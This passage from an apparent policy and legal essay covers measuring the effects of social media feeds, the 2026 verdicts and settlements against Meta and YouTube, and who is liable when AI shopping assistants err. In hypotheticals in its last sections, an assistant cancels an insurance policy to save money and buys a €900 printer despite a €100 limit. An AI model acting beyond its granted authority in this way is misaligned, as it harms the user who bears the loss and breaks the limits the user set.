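If a feed's effect grew by 0.01 standard deviations a month, it would reach 0.03 after three months, which most trials are too small to detect. After five years it would be 0.6, larger than any effect in these experiments. Nobody has shown that effects build up this way. Velez and colleagues surveyed people weekly and saw no clear growth, and the emotional effects on X apparently faded within days. But the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers who studied X's algorithm works, suggests that party loyalties may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

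Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a change to a feed worsens the sleep of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, and by the rule of thumb a trial needs 40,000 people in each group to detect it. If researchers knew who was vulnerable, they could compare only those people and would need about 16 in each group, which is how many they would expect to find among 800 users. But they would first have to find out who is prone to insomnia or depression, which many people would rather not tell a platform.

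Finally, users influence one another. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and shared. If the platform gives shares more weight for everyone, people may write more quarrelsome posts because those reach a larger audience. A trial that changes the feeds of scattered individuals can't detect this, because nearly everyone else stays on the old feed. Researchers could assign whole towns or schools to one version instead, but they would need far more people, since users in the same town resemble one another.

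### A standing duty to measure

Legislators could require the largest operators to measure these effects continuously. Researchers have already asked for parts of such a duty. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms consistently, and Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that would detect when a chatbot starts to give more political answers to the same questions. A fuller version for feeds might require:

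- a permanent comparison group of perhaps 1% of users, whose feed follows a simple published rule and doesn't change when the main feed does
- random assignment of some new users to this group on the day they join, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow
- a dated register of every important change to the system's weights and goals
- logs, kept for perhaps three years, of what the comparison group and an equally large sample of other users saw, and which posts the system considered but left out
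- outcomes that the operator and regulator agree on in advance, such as night-time use, spending and short surveys about sleep, as well as clicks
- access for outside researchers, who could repeat the analysis and check it with their own test accounts and browser extensions.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act's rules on researcher access could be a basis for the last of these. The industry is also familiar with the idea of a comparison group, since TikTok reportedly kept one to test changes meant to reduce repetitive videos.

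On a platform with 45 million users, a 1% group would contain 450,000 people. Comparing it with an equally large group of other users could reveal an average effect as small as about 0.006 standard deviations. With groups this large, almost any change will have a detectable effect, so the law would also have to specify how large an effect must be before the operator has to act, which is a political choice. Velez and colleagues consider the effect of their hidden campaign small, but note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

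Auditors could send an assistant the same requests every week from test profiles that differ in one respect, and watch for sudden changes in its answers or shortlists. They would also need some conversations donated by real users, because an operator might recognise the test profiles and treat them better.

### What measurement would cost

The financial cost looks bearable. If the comparison feed earned a fifth less per user, a 1% group would cost the operator 0.2% of its revenue, plus the cost of the logs and surveys. Privacy is a more serious concern, since the logs would show what hundreds of thousands of people read and when they were awake. Limiting detailed logs to two samples would spare most users this intrusion, but would also leave them without a record if they later wanted to complain.

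The hardest objection to measuring influence with trials is that they experiment on people. Part of the answer is that operators already change feeds without asking anyone. When the engineers raised the share weight for all users at once, they took the same risk with everybody and learned little about the result. If they had tried the change on 1% of users, they would have exposed fewer people and learned more.

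That argument excuses too much if an operator already suspects that a change is harmful. Academic researchers accept stricter limits. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content instead of increasing it, to minimise ethical concerns. Piccardi and colleagues showed some people more hostile posts, but only people who had agreed to take part. Akbulut and colleagues told participants afterwards which version of the chatbot they had used, and let them have their data removed.

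Asking for consent makes the results less representative. Only a tiny share of Facebook users joined the 2020 study, for example. A workable compromise might be to tell all users that they could be in a comparison group and let them leave it. Researchers would still count the people who left in their original group wherever they had data on them, to keep the comparison fair.

A further problem is that a comparison group goes without the new safeguard. If TikTok's group included teenagers, some of them may have kept seeing repetitive videos about sadness so that the company could find out whether its changes worked. Withholding a safeguard seems defensible only while nobody knows whether it works. In medicine, an independent board can recommend ending a trial early once one treatment is clearly better. A similar board could decide when to give a safeguard to everyone, since an operator that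 earns money from longer sessions shouldn't make that decision alone.

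## Whether an outcome can be traced to someone responsible

Comparing two large groups can show that a social media feed makes teenagers sleep less, but not which teenagers would have slept well without it or who at the company should answer for the harm. Philosophers have mostly argued about who at the company is responsible. In 2026, American judges and juries also had to consider whether a feed had harmed particular teenagers.

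### Many hands

People normally blame someone for a harm if she caused it and was at fault, because she intended it, knew about it or was careless. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that large organisations spread these two conditions over different people, so that nobody meets both. She called this the problem of many hands, a term from Dennis Thompson's work on government officials.

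Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had errors, its designers had left out hardware safety devices that earlier models had, and hospital staff could learn almost nothing from its error messages. Many people contributed to the overdoses, and each could blame someone else.

Ruth's feed works the same way. A manager wanted more sharing, an analyst found that a share weight of 5 would achieve it, and an engineer typed in the number. None of them knew about the insulation grant that Ruth would miss.

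The usual reply is that this is a problem with blaming individuals, and that we can hold the company responsible instead. Bovens lists four options for whom to hold responsible: the organisation as a whole, the people at its head, every member equally, or each member according to what they did. Nissenbaum didn't think the problem excused anyone. She wanted clear standards of care for software and strict liability for defective consumer programs, and she warned against treating compensation as a substitute for accountability. Her warning still seems right, because a company can pay for a harm without anyone in it having to explain what happened.

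### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that someone is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control it and predict its behaviour, at least in outline. A machine that keeps learning after its release may do things that its makers could neither foresee nor prevent. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame them and that there is nobody else to blame.

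The best reply is that someone always sets the objective. The engineers couldn't have predicted that Ruth would miss a grant, but they chose to reward sharing, and they could predict that fewer people would see posts that nobody shared. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified as an expert in New Mexico's case against Meta, told the court that recommendation algorithms optimize for goals set by their developers. He added that Meta could have chosen differently, for example by asking users more often what they value. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), witnesses also described an internal report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like". A company with such a report can't plausibly say that the harm was unforeseeable.

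This reply is weaker when the objective was reasonable and the harm really was a surprise. An assistant told to save money might cancel an insurance policy because of something nobody had thought to test. Matthias may be right that no one deserves blame in such a case, but someone can still be liable for the harm, as a dog's owner may be for a bite she couldn't have predicted.

### The nearest human

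Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this and developed it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, when an automated system is involved in an accident, the person nearest to it may absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its maker. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation.

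The nearest human may really be at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against bored drivers. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Both findings can be true, and blaming Vasquez alone made it easy to forget Uber's failings.

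The concept therefore needs a test to distinguish people in a crumple zone from people who are simply careless. As with human review, a good test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to change the outcome. If an employer allows a reviewer only seconds for each case, the employer should answer for the reviewer's mistakes.

### From a thousand teenagers to one

Even if everyone agrees that the company should be held responsible for any harm its feed causes, a claimant still has to show that the feed harmed her. Civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not.

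Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers develop depression without a certain feed, and 150 of every 1,000 do with it. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate among people exposed to the feed divided by the rate among people not exposed, so here it is 1.5. Of the 150 cases among exposed teenagers, 50 are extra. If nobody can tell the extra cases from the others, the chance that the feed caused any particular one is 50 in 150, or one third. In general,

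chance that the exposure caused the harm = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

All 150 teenagers fail the test, although the feed caused a third of their cases. A claimant with no other evidence passes only if the relative risk is above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, and required the claimants to show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

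The formula assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike and that the feed never prevents depression. If the feed instead caused 80 cases and prevented 30, there would still be 150 cases and a relative risk of 1.5, but the feed would have caused 53% of the cases (80 of 150), so every claimant should win.

The New Mexico judgment contains real figures of this kind, comparing high school students who used social media more than once an hour in 2023 with those who used it less. The last column below applies the formula to these figures.

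| Outcome | Relative risk for heavy users | Chance that heavy use caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of anxiety | 1.17 | 15% |
| Persistent sadness or hopelessness | 1.23 | 19% |
| Attempted suicide | 1.25 | 20% |
| Symptoms of depression | 1.36 | 26% |
| Injury in a suicide attempt | 1.38 | 28% |

Even these percentages are too high if unhappy teenagers turn to social media more, since heavy use would then be partly a result of the unhappiness. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, adjusted for the other differences recorded in the state's survey. He estimated that 26% of the young people with symptoms of depression wouldn't have had them without social media. His estimates for other problems ranged from 15% for sleep deprivation to 40% for disordered eating among younger pupils. All of these estimates are below half and concern social media in general, not Meta's apps alone.

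However, a real claimant can offer evidence about her own case. Suppose the feed adds five cases per 100 teenagers whatever their background, and only four in 100 teenagers without a family history of depression would become depressed anyway. The feed then caused five of every nine cases among teenagers without that history, or 56%. A claimant could also show that her symptoms began soon after she started using the app and eased when she stopped. Evidence like this can raise the probability that the feed caused her depression above one half, though it depends on a doctor's judgement and is much easier to dispute than a count of cases.

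### Other ways to divide the bill

The more-likely-than-not test can also make a company pay too much. If the relative risk were 2.5, there would be 250 cases, and the feed would have caused 150 of them. The chance that the feed caused any one claimant's case would be 60%, so all 250 claimants would win and the company would pay for 100 cases the feed did not cause.

Proportional liability avoids both errors by paying each claimant in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Courts have sometimes allowed it, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in 2006 for a smoker with lung cancer who had worked with asbestos.

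Market-share liability applies when a claimant knows what kind of product hurt her but not which company made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier, and had each maker pay according to its share of the market. This rule doesn't help a teenager who can't show that any feed caused her depression. If she can, a court could use the rule to divide her loss among the apps she used, but feeds differ far more than pills made to the same formula.

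The table uses the earlier example of the feed with a relative risk of 1.5 and assumes that each of the 150 cases does €10,000 of harm. The feed therefore caused €500,000 of harm.

| Rule | What the operators pay | What each of the 150 gets |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional liability | €500,000 | €3,333 |
| Proportional liability, divided by market share between two operators with 60% and 40% | €300,000 and €200,000 | €3,333 |
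| A regulator's penalty equal to the harm | €500,000, to the state | Nothing, unless the state spends it on them |

Proportional liability gives operators the right incentive, but the 50 teenagers whom the feed harmed get only a third of their loss, and the other 100 are compensated for harm it didn't cause. It could also bring more claims than the courts can handle, because with a relative risk of 1.02 every depressed user would have a claim to about 2% of her loss. A penalty seems better for very small effects, and compensation for larger ones.

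### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first American trial over compulsive app use to reach a verdict concerned one person, K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the trial. She said she had used the companies' apps compulsively since she was six. She blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, recommendations and beauty filters for her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance).

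On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both companies. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) has seven yes-or-no questions. Two concern whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether this was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The other five concern whether Meta failed to warn users of a danger it knew or should have known about, and whether this failure was also a substantial factor. The jurors answered yes to all seven, and gave the same answers about YouTube in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

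Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial but needn't be the only cause. It ordinarily doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so causation can still be hard to prove. But jurors can decide from one person's history, without a numerical estimate.

The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70% and YouTube 30%. They added $3 million in punitive damages because they found that the companies had acted with malice, fraud and oppression. Meta's share of the $6 million total is $4.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the jury deliberated for nine days and was not unanimous.

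In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July and disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (AP, 2026). YouTube has appealed too, according to KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

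The verdict avoids the problem of many hands by treating each company as one actor, so nobody had to identify the engineer who added autoplay. The jurors didn't have to single out autoplay either, because they judged the "design or operation" of the whole app. Judging the whole app makes it easier for a claimant to win but harder for the company to know what to change.

### The objections on causation and speech

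Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), thinks the companies have decent defences, particularly because it is hard for a claimant to show that a specific feature harmed her. In New Mexico, Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental illness at all. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. That seems reasonable for a civil court, which needs probability, not scientific certainty. But it also gives a judge or jury a lot of freedom, and another could easily weigh the same evidence differently.

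Critics who object on speech grounds argue that infinite scroll is harmless by itself and that any harm comes from the videos, so a claim about design is really a claim about what people posted. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico court rejected this defence because the state was complaining about features, and it relied partly on a 2024 appeals ruling that treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression.

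That ruling helps claimants less than it appears to, because if recommendations are the company's own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect them but the First Amendment might. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it curates a feed according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, which is close to how Ruth's feed works. Claims about night-time notifications and time limits therefore look safer on appeal than claims about ranking.

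### New Mexico's two cases

New Mexico sued Meta as a state, so it didn't have to prove that the apps had harmed any particular child. In the first part of the case, a jury decided whether Meta had misled the public about the risks to young people. To count the violations, the jurors estimated how many users under 18 would have stayed off the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They estimated 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

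In the second part, a judge decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions and clean up the damage, but may not close it or make it pay for illnesses it didn't cause. The judge agreed, but then used the comparison against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

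Pollution is a good comparison because it also harms a population without leaving evidence in each victim of what caused the harm. The judge accepted Ward's estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they wouldn't have had without social media. A single child whose problem had a 21% chance of being due to social media (Ward's average for those with any mental health problem) would have lost a claim for compensation. Ward's estimate still helped the state show a nuisance that affected tens of thousands of people.

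Meta also argued that other companies and other hardships had contributed. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. The judge replied that school staff had complained most about Instagram. He followed a Californian ruling on lead paint, under which a substantial contributor is liable even if others contributed. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The fund offers children help that a penalty alone would not, although they will receive services rather than money.

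The state had asked for 15 years of spending, but PPC Land reports that the fund will run for five. The court traced the harm to Meta's pursuit of engagement, but the judge refused to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithms, which left that objective largely in place.

The state's other case, about privacy, shows how loosely a penalty can be tied to the harm. In September a jury found that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data, among other things, and counted about 43.9 million violations. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was nearly $219.5 billion, more than Meta's entire revenue in 2025. On 21 October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, while Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion (Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta objects that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the misleading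 statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. Meta calls the lawsuit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech" and will appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

Meta's objection has some merit. A law against deception can sensibly punish a false statement that harmed nobody, because the next one might harm someone. But a penalty that could plausibly have been a seventh as large, or several times larger, gives a company little idea of how much its conduct harms other people.

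### Trials that ended early

K.G.M.'s trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to show how thousands of similar claims would fare. Courts have grouped more than 3,000 claims in California and more than 3,000 in the federal system. The next bellwether in California, due in July, did not take place because TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled and the claimant then dropped the case against Meta. The one after that involved two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna. TikTok and YouTube settled with them first, Meta followed at the end of October, and Snap settled on 2 November, the week opening statements were due. The terms are confidential.

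Bansal quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who says that settling a test case leaves all the questions it was meant to resolve unanswered. K.G.M.'s is still the only California test case with a verdict, and one jury's view of a user who started unusually early is weak evidence about the other cases.

The states' trial against Meta also ended early. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in federal court in Oakland in mid-August. Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August, after the head of Instagram had taken the stand but before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the District of Columbia and several territories joined the agreement, and that Texas settled separately for over $1 billion.

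Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company will pay up to $17.1 billion, but roughly $5 billion of that depends on its rivals accepting similar obligations. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and night-time access, hide their like counts by default and offer them a chronological feed. The agreement doesn't deal with infinite scroll.

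In Bovens's terms, the settlement gives Meta a new forum to answer to. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and raw data and can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. But the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't see the figures. Nissenbaum's worry about payment without explanation applies here, though less strongly than to the confidential settlements with the teenagers.

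### An assistant that buys the wrong thing

An assistant's purchase is easy to trace, because the order has a date, a price and a buyer. Deciding who should bear the loss from a bad purchase is harder. Dots and Muse both ask before making a purchase, but suppose Joel, the invented user with the contact lenses, switches to an assistant that may buy household goods costing up to €100 without asking. His printer runs low on ink, and the assistant orders €90 worth of cartridges that don't fit. He notices only after the return deadline has passed.

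If a human assistant had placed the order, the law of agency would settle most of this. An agent binds her principal, the person she acts for, when she does what he has authorised. If she exceeds her authority, she can still bind him if he gave the seller good reason to think she was authorised, but she may then owe him compensation. If she had neither actual nor apparent authority, the seller can claim compensation from her.

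Software can't take her place, because it isn't a legal person and has no money. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Most American states have also adopted a 1999 uniform law under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms. Joel's order was within his limit, so he would probably have to pay. Whether he can recover the money depends on what went wrong.

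| What went wrong | Joel's position against the seller | Joel's position against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Joel gave the assistant the wrong printer model | He has to pay | Probably no claim |
| Joel gave the right model, but the assistant misread it | He probably has to pay | A claim that the service was faulty |
| The seller's page wrongly said the cartridges fit | Repair, replacement or refund, because the goods don't match their description | He probably doesn't need one |
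| The assistant bought a €900 printer despite the €100 limit | Uncertain | A strong claim that the service was faulty |

The claim for a faulty service has limited use. A 2019 EU directive requires digital services to work as the contract promises, and it generally applies even if the user provides personal data instead of money. Its remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. A lower price doesn't help someone who uses a free assistant, and the directive leaves compensation for the €90 to national law. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

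The €900 printer is a harder case because the seller couldn't see Joel's limit. Joel arguably gave the seller reason to trust the order when he let the assistant use his account and card. Under a sensible rule in a model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, the seller can't rely on an automated act if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew this or should have known. One €900 printer would look like a normal order to a shop, but the shop should check if a private customer orders 90. But the model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

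Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge counts when only machines are involved. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades because it looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules but works badly for a learning assistant, since no programmer had a printer cartridge in mind. Matthias's argument therefore has some practical force here.

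A company can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming its own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

An operator has a better chance of shifting the loss to the user. It could ask Joel to approve every order with a message such as "Printer ink, €90", and then point to his approval when the cartridges don't fit. Unless the message named both the cartridge and his printer, he couldn't have caught the mistake. The operator would have made him a moral crumple zone, and his approval shouldn't count for much.

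Whether the operator owes Joel the care and loyalty of a human agent is also unsettled. Calling the assistant his instrument suggests that the operator doesn't, but unlike the makers of most instruments, the operator keeps adjusting the assistant and may earn a commission on how it is used. American payment rules protect customers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not against transfers by a person to whom they gave access to their account. Those rules were written with people in mind, so how they apply to an assistant is unclear.

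It seems fairest to make Joel pay for his wrong instructions, the seller for its wrong descriptions, and the operator for everything the assistant misreads or does beyond its limits. The operator can see which errors recur and can spread their cost across all purchases. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and the average loss is €50, covering the losses costs five cents a purchase. The main risk is that people would blame the assistant for purchases they merely regret, so the operator would need a log of their instructions.

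The assistant may also have relied on a price-comparison agent that another company runs, which brings back the problem of many hands. Joel can't be expected to find out which program confused two printers. He should be able to claim from the operator he dealt with, and that operator can pursue the other company under the contract between them.
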